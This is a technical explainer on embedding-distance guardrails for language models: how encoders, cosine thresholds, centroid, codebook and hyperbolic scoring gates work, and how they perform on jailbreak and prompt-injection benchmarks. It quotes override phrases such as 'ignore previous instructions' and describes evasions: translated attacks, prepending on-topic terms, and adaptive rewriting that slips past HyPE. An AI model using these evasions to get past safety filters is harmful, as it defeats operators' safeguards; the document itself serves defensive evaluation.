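# Embedding-distance gates as guardrails for language models: what cosine and distance thresholds can and cannot detect

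## What is an embedding-distance gate?

An embedding-distance gate filters text that goes into or comes out of a language model. It converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, measures how close that embedding is to one or more stored embeddings, and blocks or passes the text depending on whether the result is above or below a fixed threshold. Vendors sell these gates as one kind of guardrail, a check that runs outside the model and does not depend on what the model has learned to refuse. Operators use them to guard against jailbreaks (prompts written to get a model past its safety training) and prompt injections (text that inserts new instructions for a model), and to keep chatbots on topic, for example by limiting a shop's support bot to orders and refunds.

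A keyword filter can do some of this, but it misses any attack that avoids the keywords. In an example from *Semantic contains*, Cloud APIM's documentation for an embedding-distance gate, the gate stores the phrase "how to hack a system". It blocks "Tell me how to break into a computer", which contains neither "hack" nor "system", and lets through a question about the weather.

An encoder is a model that turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The gate calculates how close this embedding is to stored embeddings, called anchors, and compares the result with a fixed number, called the threshold. Those last two steps are arithmetic, so what a gate can detect depends first on where the encoder places texts.

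### How an encoder places texts

*Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) described a design that most encoders still resemble. The design starts from BERT, an early language model that outputs one vector (a list of numbers, read as a point or a direction in space) for every word or word fragment. Averaging those vectors gives a single vector of the same length for any text. Without further training, that average is a poor guide to meaning. Across seven collections of sentence pairs rated for similarity, the closeness of averaged BERT vectors had a rank correlation of about 0.55 with the ratings, compared with 0.61 for averages of older word vectors. Further training on about a million labelled sentence pairs raised BERT's correlation to 0.75.

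That further training is what arranges the space. One version of it uses triplets: a reference text *a*, a similar text *p* and a dissimilar text *n*. Training adjusts the encoder to make this quantity small:

max(‖a − p‖ − ‖a − n‖ + 1, 0)

Here ‖a − p‖ is the straight-line distance between the embeddings of *a* and *p*. The quantity reaches zero once *p* is at least 1 unit closer to *a* than *n* is. Until then, training moves *p* closer to *a* and *n* farther away. Nearly all current encoders learn from labelled pairs in a similar way, according to the survey *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (2025).

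The meaning of "similar", though, depends on how people chose the training examples. Reimers and Gurevych also trained an encoder on 1.8 million triplets from Wikipedia, in which two sentences count as similar if they come from the same section of an article. In one triplet, a sentence about Alice Arnold joining the BBC's radio drama company in 1988 is paired with a similar sentence about her gaining media attention in 2012. The dissimilar text, from another section, is about her playing golf. The two "similar" sentences report quite different facts about the same part of her life. For other encoders, the relation is different again. Galinkin and Sablotny (2025) point out in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* that some learn to place questions near their answers.

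The choice of dissimilar texts matters just as much. A common shortcut is to use the other texts in the same training batch. This is efficient, since *n* pairs yield *n*² comparisons, but *Advancing Vietnamese Information Retrieval with Learning Objective and Benchmark* (2025) notes that texts drawn at random can be too obviously different. An encoder can tell a recipe from a mortgage contract by subject alone, so such pairs do little to train it to separate two texts that make different claims about the same subject. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) addressed this by adding texts that share many words with the reference text but contradict its meaning.

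Two embeddings can be close together because the texts have the same meaning, cover the same subject, or use the same words. *What is in a name?* (2025) illustrates this with three stories. Two have nearly the same plot but different character names, while the third has a different plot but shares its character's name with one of them. In most of the encoders tested, the shared name contributed more to similarity than the shared plot did.

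Even a tiny change in wording can affect the distance. Vigil's *Security scanner for LLM prompts*, the page of an open-source tool, lists the stored attacks nearest to the prompt "Ignore previous instructions", including "Ignore earlier instructions" at a distance of 0.032 and "Ignore earlier instruction" at 0.071. The missing "s" more than doubled the distance without changing the intent, though both distances are probably small enough for any sensible gate to block the prompt.

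### Measuring closeness

The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator of cosine similarity is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. Dividing by the vectors' lengths makes the result depend only on their directions. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

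In practice, the cosine scores of real texts run from 0 to 1, according to *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025), and the useful part of that range can be much narrower. According to *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026), the scores of related texts, even ones that express opposite sentiments, typically fall within a band only 0.05 to 0.10 wide. Texts with opposite meanings do not have embeddings that point in opposite directions; in an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), negating a long sentence about grant funding left the cosine at 0.98.

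Some tools report cosine distance instead, which is one minus the cosine similarity. Others use Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line kind. For vectors of length one the choice makes no difference to which texts count as closer, because

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2(a · b) = 1 + 1 − 2 cos(a, b) = 2(1 − cos(a, b))

Euclidean distance falls whenever cosine rises, so the two measures rank texts identically, and every threshold on one has an exact equivalent on the other.

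Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries (768 to 4,096 in the four encoders that Galinkin and Sablotny tried), but three are enough for an example. Suppose the anchor's embedding is (1, 0, 0) and the new text's is (0.8, 0.6, 0). Both have length one, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.

- The dot product, and so the cosine similarity, is 0.8.
- The cosine distance is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.
- The Euclidean distance is √(0.2² + 0.6²) = √0.4, or about 0.63, which agrees with √(2 × 0.2).

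If a gate blocks everything with a cosine similarity of 0.65 or more to this anchor, it blocks the text. This is the same as blocking everything within a Euclidean distance of √(2 × 0.35), or about 0.84, of the anchor. A text embedded at (0.6, 0.8, 0) has a cosine similarity of 0.6, so it passes.

The equivalence between cosine and Euclidean distance requires vectors of length one. Galinkin and Sablotny found that Euclidean distance was so much worse than cosine at detecting jailbreaks that they left out its results. Vectors of length one would have had the same nearest neighbours under both measures, so the gap suggests that either the vectors had unequal lengths or the researchers used the two scores differently to reach a verdict.

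### Deny gates, allow gates and where they sit

A deny gate stores bad examples as anchors and blocks any text close to them. An allow gate stores good examples and blocks any text far from all of them. If (1, 0, 0) in the example above were an allow anchor with the same threshold, the gate would instead pass the text with a cosine of 0.8 and block the one with 0.6. WSO2's *Semantic Prompt Guard*, the manual for a commercial gate, describes an allow gate for a coding assistant with anchors such as "write code" and "debug this function". The gate blocks any prompt that resembles none of them.

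A deny gate lets through a new attack that doesn't resemble anything on its list, while an allow gate refuses anything its author didn't foresee, including small talk. API7's *Semantic Screening Guardrails* warns that an "ok, thanks" in the middle of a support conversation resembles none of the approved topics and can get the whole request rejected. API7's product can run both lists at once, and a match on the deny list then takes precedence.

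A gate can also be placed on the input side, where it screens prompts before they reach the model, or on the output side, where it screens the model's answers before they reach the user. WSO2's gate screens prompts; API7, Cloud APIM and Vigil offer both placements.

Switching a gate between prompts and answers may take a single line of configuration, but it changes the kind of text the gate must recognize. Cloud APIM's sample configuration applies one list of phrases to both, including "how to hack a system", which is something a user would type. A model that complied would write instructions, which may look rather different from the question. API7 therefore tells its customers to set an output gate's threshold using their own model's responses. Output screening also adds a delay that input screening does not, because the gate needs the complete answer. API7 holds back the answer, which would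 otherwise appear word by word, until all of it has passed.

### Where the method came from, and why people use it

Searching for the nearest embedding was routine before anyone used it as a guardrail. Reimers and Gurevych were already considering uses such as finding the existing Quora question that best matches a new one. In May 2023, *Rebuff* (Pienaar and Anver, 2023) presented a prompt-injection detector that compared new prompts with the embeddings of earlier attacks, stored in a vector database built for fast nearest-neighbour search. Vigil, whose sample output dates from September 2023, works the same way. Both tools combine the distance check with other detectors.

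NVIDIA's toolkit NeMo Guardrails is a more complicated predecessor. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which each application stores sample user messages with labels such as "ask about headline numbers". The toolkit embeds an incoming message, finds the most similar samples (five in the paper's example) and adds them to a prompt. A language model then writes the label that determines what the bot does next, so distance is only used to pick the examples. That version also used a language model, with no distance threshold, to check for harmful prompts and answers. NVIDIA's *Configuration YAML Schema Reference* now lists a mode that matches messages to labels by embeddings alone, with a similarity threshold, but it is off by default.

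An embedding-distance gate is fast because it compares texts that have been encoded separately. The original BERT has to process two texts together to compare them, so finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences takes nearly 50 million runs, which Reimers and Gurevych put at about 65 hours. With an encoder that processes each sentence separately, the same job took about 5 seconds to compute the embeddings and 0.01 seconds to compare them. A gate can also embed its anchors once and store them, so checking a new text takes one pass through the encoder and some multiplication.

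An embedding-distance gate can also save considerable money. Cloud APIM runs a small encoder on the operator's own machine and makes no outside calls, while Rebedea and colleagues estimated that their chain of language-model calls cost about three times as much as an ordinary reply and took about three times as long.

The rules are also easy to change. An operator who sees a new attack can add its text to the list without training anything, and Vigil has a command for this. Rebuff can extend its own list. It hides a secret "canary" word in the prompt, and if the word appears in the model's answer, it stores the embedding of the input that exposed it. Anchors and new texts must be embedded with the same encoder (a requirement stated on Vigil's page), so an operator who changes encoders has to embed the whole list again.

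Vigil's creator, Adam Swanda, told Help Net Security (*Vigil*) that he saw the tool more as a demonstration of what was possible than as something to use directly in production.

### Counting the errors

Two rates describe how a gate performs at a given threshold. The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of harmful texts that it blocks. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it blocks. Arize's *Guardrails*, the documentation of another vendor's deny gate, reports that the gate blocked 86.43% of 656 jailbreak prompts (its true positive rate) and 13.95% of 2,000 regular ones (its false positive rate). The test covered only prompts, although Arize also offers the gate for model outputs. The anchors came from the same public dataset as the test prompts, which probably inflates the recall. The regular prompts were role-play texts that resemble jailbreaks, which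 probably makes the false positive rate higher than it would be on everyday traffic.

Both rates change with the threshold, so researchers often report the AUC, which does not. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores as more harmful than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

Suppose a deny gate scores ten prompts by their cosine to its anchor:

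| | Cosine similarity to the anchor |
|---|---|
| 3 harmful prompts | 0.70, 0.58, 0.55 |
| 7 harmless prompts | 0.62, 0.45, 0.40, 0.33, 0.30, 0.21, 0.15 |

There are 3 × 7 = 21 ways to pair a harmful prompt with a harmless one. The harmful prompt at 0.70 scores higher than all seven harmless ones, and the other two each score higher than six. That makes 19 of 21 pairs, an AUC of about 0.90. Yet a threshold of 0.65 blocks only one of the three harmful prompts, and any threshold low enough to block a second also blocks the harmless prompt at 0.62. A threshold of 0.55 blocks all three harmful prompts and that harmless one, for a false positive rate of one in seven.

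The AUC doesn't show this because it gives each of the six easy harmless prompts as much weight as the awkward one. With more texts, the gap between the AUC and performance at a usable threshold can become extreme. Suppose 50 of 1,000 harmless prompts score above every harmful prompt and the other 950 score below every one. The AUC is 0.95, yet any threshold that blocks fewer than 5% of the harmless prompts catches no harmful prompts. Some harmless prompts might well score this high. For example, a lecturer who asks why "ignore previous instructions" works as an attack is using the attacker's own words.

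## How does a gate turn anchors and distances into a decision?

The worked examples above compared each text with one anchor. Most real gates store several anchors, and some store thousands, so they need a scoring rule, a formula that reduces the distances to a single number to compare with the threshold. Each rule can only block regions of a certain shape, and a shape that fits one kind of harm may fit another badly.

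Embeddings of length one all lie on the surface of a sphere. This sphere has hundreds of dimensions, but an ordinary globe is a good enough picture for most of what follows.

### One centroid

The simplest rule averages the embeddings e₁, …, e_N of some example texts and scores a new text *q* by its cosine to that average, called the centroid:

c = (e₁ + … + e_N) / N

s(q) = cos(q, c)

*Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation* (Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi, 2026) presents an allow gate of this kind for a chatbot about Japanese export controls. The gate is meant to stop people from using an expensive model for free on unrelated questions. It averages the embeddings of 86 expert-written questions, such as "What kind of satellites are regulated?", and refuses any prompt whose cosine similarity to that average is below a threshold.

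Texts whose cosine similarity to an anchor meets the threshold form a cap around it, a round patch like the part of a globe north of some latitude. With a threshold of 0.65, the cap extends about 49.5 degrees from the anchor. Mahalanobis distance, which researchers have tried on vectors from inside language models, would stretch the cap in the directions where the examples vary most. A cap suits texts that are all about one thing, such as messages on a support bot's subject or rewordings of "ignore previous instructions".

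Averaging works much less well for a mixed list. Suppose a deny gate averages three harmful texts on unrelated subjects, and an idealized encoder places them at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The centroid is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), and its cosine to each text is only 0.577. At a threshold of 0.65, the gate lets through all three examples but blocks a text at (0.577, 0.577, 0.577), midway between them. Lowering the threshold to 0.57 blocks the examples, but also everything between them.

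This happens because, for embeddings of length one, the centroid score is the average of the text's cosines to all the examples, divided by the length of the centroid. A text that is moderately similar to everything on the list therefore scores higher than a text identical to one item and unlike the rest. The problem is milder but still present with real examples, which are rarely at right angles to one another. If 86 examples all have a cosine of 0.5 to one another, each has a cosine of about 0.71 to their centroid.

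### The nearest entry in a codebook

A codebook gate keeps every example as a separate anchor and uses only the best match:

s(q) = max (q · c), over all entries c in the codebook

Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, tested this rule as a deny gate on prompts, with a codebook of 13,811 English attack prompts. The gate blocks a union of caps, one around each entry. With the three examples above and the same threshold of 0.65, a codebook gate reverses the centroid gate's decisions, blocking all three examples and passing the text in the middle, whose highest cosine with any of them is 0.577.

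A union of caps can cover harms that have nothing in common, as long as each new attack resembles a known one. It therefore suits jailbreak templates, which people copy and share with small changes. It is less suited to a category such as "dangerous advice", where the next request may be about a topic that no anchor covers. Alanova and colleagues found their gate much weaker on varied harmful requests than on templated attacks.

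Under the best-match rule, any single entry can block a text on its own, so one harmless prompt mislabelled as an attack blocks everything close to it. The same mistake among 86 averaged examples would barely move the centroid. At a fixed threshold, adding entries can only enlarge the blocked region, so it can never lower the false positive rate. When Alanova and colleagues went from a quarter of their codebook to all of it, the share of harmful English prompts blocked on one benchmark rose from 94.8% to 98.1%, and the share of harmless ones blocked rose from 63.2% to 80.1%. The threshold in that comparison was evidently very loose. A stricter one would shrink the region each entry blocks, but adding entries still could not lower the false positive rate.

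### Harmful anchors against safe ones

Both rules so far measure closeness to one kind of text. A two-sided rule stores harmful and safe anchors and subtracts one similarity from the other. With a single anchor on each side, it is:

s(q) = q · a_safe − q · a_harm = q · (a_safe − a_harm)

The gate blocks the text if the score is too low. The second form shows that the subtraction cancels whatever the two anchors have in common. Suppose the first coordinate of an embedding records the subject of a text and the second records whether it asks for something harmful. The harmful anchor is (0.96, 0.28, 0) and the safe one, on the same subject, is (0.96, −0.28, 0). The safe anchor minus the harmful one is (0, −0.56, 0), so the subject does not affect the score.

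| New text | Cosine to harmful anchor | Cosine to safe anchor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, same subject: (0.8, 0.2, 0.566) | 0.824 | 0.712 | −0.112 |
| Harmless, same subject: (0.8, −0.2, 0.566) | 0.712 | 0.824 | +0.112 |
| Unrelated: (0, 0.1, 0.995) | 0.028 | −0.028 | −0.056 |

A deny gate with only the harmful anchor and a threshold of 0.65 blocks both the harmful and the harmless text on the subject. The two-sided gate blocks the harmful text and allows the harmless one, but with its threshold at zero it also blocks the unrelated text, whose embedding is almost at right angles to both anchors but slightly closer to the harmful one.

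With a threshold of zero, the two-sided rule divides the sphere in half with a plane through its centre. Every text falls in one half or the other, even if it is far from both anchors. A plane also cuts off a cap, but that plane is perpendicular to the anchor's direction and usually lies well away from the centre. The two-sided rule therefore suits a harm that has harmless lookalikes on the same subject, provided that the encoder captures some of the difference between them in the embedding. Real encoders have no coordinate reserved for harmful intent, and the difference may be faint.

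Rzepka and colleagues compared their centroid gate with a support vector machine, a trained classifier that also divides the space with a plane but learns the plane's position from labelled examples of on-topic and off-topic prompts. When they put one to five export-control terms in front of off-topic prompts to get them accepted, the centroid gate resisted better. A likely reason is that a few borrowed terms can move a text across a plane between two groups without bringing it close to the centre of the permitted group.

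### HoloAegis and its smoothed score

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HoloAegis*, describe a gate with many anchors on each side. For each side it calculates a quantity U from the *k* anchors nearest to the text:

U(q; A) = −τ log [ (1/k) Σ exp((q · a − 1)/τ) ]

The sum runs over those *k* anchors, log is the natural logarithm, and τ is a positive number that controls the smoothing. The defaults are k = 10 and τ = 0.05. The paper presents U as an energy, by analogy with physics, but it is easier to treat it as a kind of average distance that gives near anchors much more weight than far ones. The score is then

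s(q) = U(q; harmful anchors) − U(q; safe anchors)

A high score means the text is far from the harmful anchors and close to the safe ones, so the gate blocks texts that score below its threshold.

With k = 1 there is only one term, so the logarithm undoes the exponential and U = 1 − q · a, the ordinary cosine distance. The score becomes (1 − q · a_harm) − (1 − q · a_safe), which is the difference of cosines from the previous rule.

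With k = 2, τ = 0.05 and harmful anchors at cosines of 0.8 and 0.6, the calculation goes like this:

- For the nearer anchor, (0.8 − 1)/0.05 = −4, and exp(−4) ≈ 0.01832.
- For the farther anchor, (0.6 − 1)/0.05 = −8, and exp(−8) ≈ 0.00034.
- The mean of the two is about 0.00933, and its logarithm is about −4.675.
- U is therefore 0.05 × 4.675, or about 0.234.

U lies between the smaller cosine distance, 0.2, and the plain average of the two, 0.3. It is nearer to 0.2 because the closer anchor supplies 98% of the sum. U exceeds 0.2 by 0.034, roughly τ log 2, a penalty for having only one anchor close by. If both cosine similarities had been 0.8, U would have been exactly 0.2. With ten anchors, the penalty for a lone match can reach 0.05 × log 10, or about 0.115.

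So smoothing gives a match more weight when neighbouring anchors agree with it, which can change the verdict. Suppose the two nearest safe anchors to the same text have cosines of 0.78 and 0.77. The text leans harmful if the gate compares only the nearest anchor on each side, because the harmful anchor's cosine is 0.8. But U for the safe side is about 0.225, which is less than the harmful side's 0.234, so the smoothed score is slightly positive and the text leans safe. Two safe anchors that are almost as close have outweighed a single harmful one, which might be mislabelled or atypical. In the same way, the gate would let through a real attack that resembled only one known example.

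A very small τ gives the nearest-anchor rule, and a very large one makes U the average distance to the *k* anchors. In practice, the choice of τ seems to matter little. On prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real messages to a chatbot, the AUC stayed between 0.947 and 0.959 as Li and colleagues varied τ from 0.01 to 1 and *k* from 5 to 50. It was 0.952 at τ = 0.01 and *k* = 5, the settings in that range closest to the nearest-anchor rule. A simple cosine threshold on the toxic examples alone scored 0.904 in the same paper. Most of the improvement over that threshold therefore seems to come from the safe anchors and the way Li and colleagues made the anchors, and little from the smoothing.

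With hundreds of anchors on each side, the boundary can bend around separate groups of harmful texts. At k = 1 and a threshold of zero, it consists of flat pieces because each text takes the label of its nearest anchor, and smoothing rounds off the corners. The boundary can follow a harm that forms several tight clusters with harmless texts in between, but the harmful texts do have to cluster. The gate separated sexual content, which has a distinctive vocabulary, better than illegal acts, a label that covers financial crime, drugs, privacy violations and more.

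### How anchors are made

An operator can write anchors by hand, such as the phrase "how to hack a system" in Cloud APIM's sample configuration. This needs no data, but the list contains only what its author thought of, in wording that real users may not use. Alternatively, the operator can collect real examples and either store them all or average them.

HoloAegis uses K-means clustering, a compromise between a single centroid and a codebook. The algorithm starts with *K* points in the embedding space, assigns each example to its nearest point, moves each point to the average of its assigned examples, and repeats until the points stop moving. The final points are the anchors. Setting K = 1 gives a single centroid, and using as many clusters as examples gives a codebook. Li and colleagues normally use K = 300, but their jailbreak data had only 95 positive examples, which limited them to at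 most 95 anchors for that data.

The right number of anchors depends on how varied the texts are. Thirty anchors did as well as the maximum on jailbreak prompts. On a benchmark of hallucinations (false claims in a model's output), the AUC rose from 0.770 with 30 anchors to 0.828 with 300. Averaging within clusters also reduces the effect of unusual examples. When Li and colleagues repeatedly redrew a sample of 30,000 examples per side, the variance of the scores was 4 to 15 times lower with clustered anchors than with the whole sample as anchors. The clustered anchors used 3.2 MB of memory, and the full set used 132 MB.

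The HoloAegis and codebook papers both call their gates "training-free". This is true of the encoder, whose weights stay fixed, but the gates still learn from labelled examples. Li and colleagues used 85% of each benchmark's training data to make anchors and the other 15% to set the threshold. The first version of their paper called the method "zero-shot", a term for systems that have seen no examples of the task. The second version dropped the term because the method uses labelled examples.

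The codebook took even more labelling. Alanova and colleagues started from 15,237 prompts that a public dataset marks as unsafe, removed duplicates, fragments and malformed text, and kept a prompt only if at least one of two trained guard models also classified it as unsafe. They also used labelled data to set the threshold. The centroid gate needs the least labelling, but Rzepka and colleagues still used 86 off-topic questions alongside the 86 on-topic ones to choose its threshold. For all of these gates, what counts as harmful or relevant depends on whoever labelled the examples.

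### Hyperbolic distance

Some developers have tried replacing the distance measure with distance in hyperbolic space, a curved space whose volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre. This suits tree-like data, where the number of branches multiplies at each level. Hyperbolic space is often represented as a Poincaré ball, a map that fits all of it inside an ordinary ball, with equal steps on the map representing longer distances toward the edge.

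Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, an audit of similarity checks in software for AI agents, came across a program that took ordinary embeddings of length one, projected them into a Poincaré ball and ranked texts by hyperbolic distance. Frias proved that this last step achieves nothing. The usual projection sends a vector *v* to

[tanh(√c ‖v‖) / (√c ‖v‖)] v

where *c* sets how strongly the space curves. If every vector has length one, the factor in brackets is the same for all of them. Every text lands at the same distance from the centre, and the hyperbolic distance between two texts *u* and *v* simplifies to

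d(u, v) = (1/√c) arcosh(1 + ½ sinh²(2√c) ‖u − v‖²)

For vectors of length one, ‖u − v‖ depends only on the cosine. Hyperbolic and Euclidean distance therefore both fall as the cosine rises, and all three measures give the same ranking of texts. Frias checked the formula numerically on 400 vectors and got identical rankings.

With c = 1, the single-anchor gate's cosine threshold of 0.65 is equivalent to a hyperbolic distance threshold of about 2.41. A text with a cosine of 0.8 is at a hyperbolic distance of 1.96, and a text with a cosine of 0.6 is at 2.52, so the gate blocks the first and passes the second, as it did with the cosine threshold.

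The result covers any rule that uses one distance or the smallest of several, but it does not fully cover rules that subtract distances. A difference of 0.1 between two cosines becomes about 0.48 in hyperbolic distance if the cosines are 0.9 and 0.8, but only about 0.12 if they are 0.3 and 0.2. The projection could therefore change some verdicts of a two-sided gate with a threshold other than zero, but it would still add no information about the texts.

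*Hyperbolic vs Euclidean Embeddings in Few-Shot Learning* (Moreira, Costeira and colleagues, 2023) had already shown that hyperbolic distance depends only on the angle when all points are equally far from the centre. In its image-recognition experiments, embeddings often ended up equally far from the centre even when the encoder had been trained in hyperbolic space from the start. An ordinary encoder with fixed-length vectors then matched or beat the hyperbolic one. It seems that hyperbolic training can help a gate only if distance from the centre varies between texts and is related to harm.

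### HyPE

Both conditions hold for HyPE, a gate designed to screen prompts for image generation and image search (Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues, 2026, *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization*). Its encoder reads at most 77 word fragments, so a typical chatbot answer would be too long for it to read in full.

Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues (2025) introduced the encoder, HySAC, in *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models*. They started from CLIP, which places images and their captions in a shared embedding space, and trained it further on 165,000 sets, each containing a safe image, its caption, and unsafe versions of both. The training treats the unsafe version as a special case of the safe one and pushes it farther from the origin, the central point of the space. HyPE uses the origin as its only anchor and blocks any prompt whose distance from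 it exceeds a radius R.

Frias's proof does not apply here because HySAC's vectors differ in length. The formulas for HySAC's projection imply that a text's hyperbolic distance from the origin equals the ordinary length of its vector just before the projection, so HyPE's decision amounts to a threshold on vector length. Training in hyperbolic space connects that length to safety. Scaling the vectors to length one, as most gates do, would erase the signal.

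The training objective also matters more than the curvature alone. Poppi and colleagues trained a version of their model without the part of the objective that places unsafe captions beyond safe images. This version still used hyperbolic space, but when given an unsafe caption and a mixed pool of images, it ranked the matching safe image first 1.4% of the time, compared with 30.5% for the full model. This was a retrieval test, so it is only indirect evidence about blocking prompts.

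HyPE chooses R from harmless prompts alone, by minimizing

½R² + (1/(nν)) Σ max(0, dᵢ − R)

where dᵢ is the distance of the *i*-th of *n* harmless prompts from the origin and ν is a setting, here 0.0325. The first term shrinks the radius and the second penalizes harmless prompts left outside it. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the two balance when a share νR of the harmless prompts lies outside, so R is in effect a percentile of their distances. Maljkovic and colleagues accordingly describe HyPE as trained only on harmless prompts. That is true of R, but the encoder had already learned from labelled unsafe captions.

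Those captions came from ViSU, the dataset on which HyPE does best. On ViSU's test prompts, HyPE caught 98% of the harmful ones, and 98% of the prompts it blocked were harmful. It also let through 99% of ordinary image captions from another dataset. A harder test used 182 harmful prompts from a third source, each paired with a harmless rewrite. HyPE caught 93% of the harmful prompts, but only 68% of the prompts it blocked were harmful, which means it blocked about 44% of the harmless rewrites.

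The appendix to *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization* supports the hyperbolic encoder by measuring how often a text's five nearest neighbours share its label, safe or unsafe. They do 91% of the time with HySAC and 78% with the original CLIP. But HySAC was also trained on labelled pairs and CLIP was not, so the improvement could come from the geometry, the labels, or both.

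Maljkovic and colleagues also attacked HyPE with full knowledge of its encoder and radius, rewriting 1,000 prompts to stay close to a harmful target while falling inside R. As they gave more weight to evasion, the share of attacks that HyPE caught fell from 99% to 12%, with 80% still caught at an intermediate setting. They argue that the prompts that got through had mostly lost their harmful content, citing sample prompts and the images these produced.

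## Which harmful texts do these gates catch, and which do they miss?

Embedding-distance gates catch attacks that reuse a known template, often even when it has been translated, but miss most harmful requests that people write in their own words. Nearly all the evidence comes from tests on prompts. The most detailed test is the codebook study by Alanova and colleagues, in which a gate compares each prompt with a stored list of English attacks.

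### Templates and varied requests

Alanova and colleagues tested the gate on four public datasets. The attacks in the codebook came from one of them, prompt-injection-safety. The safe-guard-prompt-injection dataset ("safe-guard" below) consists mainly of injections and standard jailbreaks. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests, which follow no common pattern, and 100 harmless ones. Aegis 2.0, from NVIDIA, is a large and very mixed collection of safe and unsafe content.

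To find out whether English anchors work in other languages, the researchers translated the prompts into Russian, Chinese and Arabic, once with Google Translate and once with M2M100, a small open translation model. They tried three multilingual encoders. These are the results for BGE-M3, their main one, where each range covers the six translated versions:

| Dataset | AUC, English | AUC, translated | Recall at a 1% false positive rate, English | Same, translated |
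|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe-guard | 0.993 | 0.977–0.991 | 91.9% | 78.5–87.7% |
| prompt-injection-safety | 0.830 | 0.765–0.810 | 25.6% | 20.1–22.8% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.719 | 0.661–0.704 | 23.0% | 14.0–21.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.620 | 0.595–0.631 | 3.3% | 4.5–6.4% |

The gate is close to useless on Aegis 2.0 at this setting. It catches 3.3% of the harmful prompts, while blocking 1% of all prompts at random would catch 1% of them.

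The paper's two tables of AUCs disagree in places. The table in the main results gives 0.847 to 0.884 for the translated safe-guard prompts, with 0.884 for Google's Chinese translation. If the appendix is correct, 0.884 is too low. The appendix lists a threshold where 94.7% of those Chinese attacks score above it and 96.4% of the harmless prompts score below it. Any attack above the threshold outscores any harmless prompt below it, so the AUC is at least 0.947 × 0.964, or about 0.91. The higher AUCs in the paper's other table are consistent with this, and the table above uses them. For JailbreakBench in English, the paper gives both 0.618 and 0.719, and the appendix doesn't show which is correct.

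Alanova and colleagues describe good transfer on the two datasets of standard attack templates and poor results on the two varied ones. At a 1% false positive rate, though, the results on prompt-injection-safety are much closer to those on JailbreakBench than to those on safe-guard. The gate misses three quarters of the attacks in prompt-injection-safety, even in English and with a codebook from the same dataset, possibly because the dataset isn't all templates. HiddenLayer's *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets* lists separate labels in it for injections and for harmful requests, and a plain harmful request needs no template. The evidence that a codebook works at a strict threshold therefore comes from one of the four datasets.

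On that dataset, translation reduced recall surprisingly little, from 91.9% in English to 87.7% in Google's Chinese and 78.5% in M2M100's Arabic. Google's translations were easier to catch than M2M100's in all three languages, presumably because a clean translation stays closer to the English original. Translated prompts also score lower overall. The threshold that gives a 1% false positive rate is 0.679 for English and 0.658 for Arabic, so an operator who keeps the English threshold will catch fewer Arabic attacks than the table shows.

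The choice of encoder matters most at strict thresholds, and the AUC may not show this. On Google's Arabic translation of JailbreakBench, multilingual-e5-large had a slightly higher AUC than BGE-M3 (0.734 against 0.704), but at a 1% false positive rate it caught 5 of the 100 harmful requests, while BGE-M3 caught 21. Every encoder did poorly on Aegis 2.0, where the highest recall in any language was 7.3%.

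### The 96% fall in successful attacks

Alanova and colleagues also sent the harmful prompts to three language models, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-3.5, and counted how many attacks succeeded with and without the gate. On average, the gate reduced successful attacks by 96.2% on prompt-injection-safety, 50.0% on safe-guard, 43.7% on JailbreakBench and 18.6% on Aegis 2.0.

The gate separates harmful from harmless prompts far better on safe-guard than on prompt-injection-safety, yet it appears to prevent far fewer attacks on safe-guard. This is probably because the thresholds were different.

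The paper doesn't state the threshold behind the 96.2%, but its appendix lets us estimate how loose it was. For each language and model, the appendix lists how many attacks got past the gate and succeeded, both as a count and as a percentage of all the attacks that got past. With M2M100's Russian prompts and Qwen3-4B, five attacks succeeded, which was 62.5%, so eight got past. The same calculation for the other translations gives between 4 and 14 out of 500, so the gate blocked 97% to 99% of the translated attacks. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, it blocks 20% to 23% of them.

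In a separate test on this dataset, the full codebook blocked 70% to 91% of translated attacks and 29% to 55% of harmless translated prompts. Catching 97% or more of the attacks would take a looser threshold, which could only increase the number of harmless prompts blocked. In English, the gate caught about 98% of attacks in the same test, but, as mentioned earlier, it also blocked 80% of harmless prompts. Unless the 500 attacks overlapped with the codebook, which would make them unusually easy to match, the 96.2% comes from a gate that blocks too many harmless prompts to be usable.

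The paper proposes a single threshold of 0.66 for all languages and describes it as approximating a 1% false positive rate, but its appendix contradicts this for prompt-injection-safety. Even at the stricter threshold of 0.725, the gate blocks 28.4% of the harmless English prompts. Reducing that to about 1% takes a threshold of 0.79.

The 50% fall on safe-guard is the more impressive result. The same division gives a block rate of roughly 70% to 77% for translated attacks, which matches the appendix results at a threshold of 0.70, where the false positive rate is only 0.1% to 0.3%. The counts for translated prompts on JailbreakBench match a setting that also blocked 32% to 46% of harmless requests, and those on Aegis 2.0 match one that blocked about 7% to 10%.

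Blocking 70% of attacks on safe-guard prevents less than 70% of the successful ones, because the attacks that get through tend to be more likely than average to succeed. Of all the attacks that M2M100 translated into Russian, 18.8% succeeded against Qwen3-4B, compared with 31% of those that got past the gate. Perhaps the gate and the model's safety training both catch the best-known templates and miss less familiar attacks.

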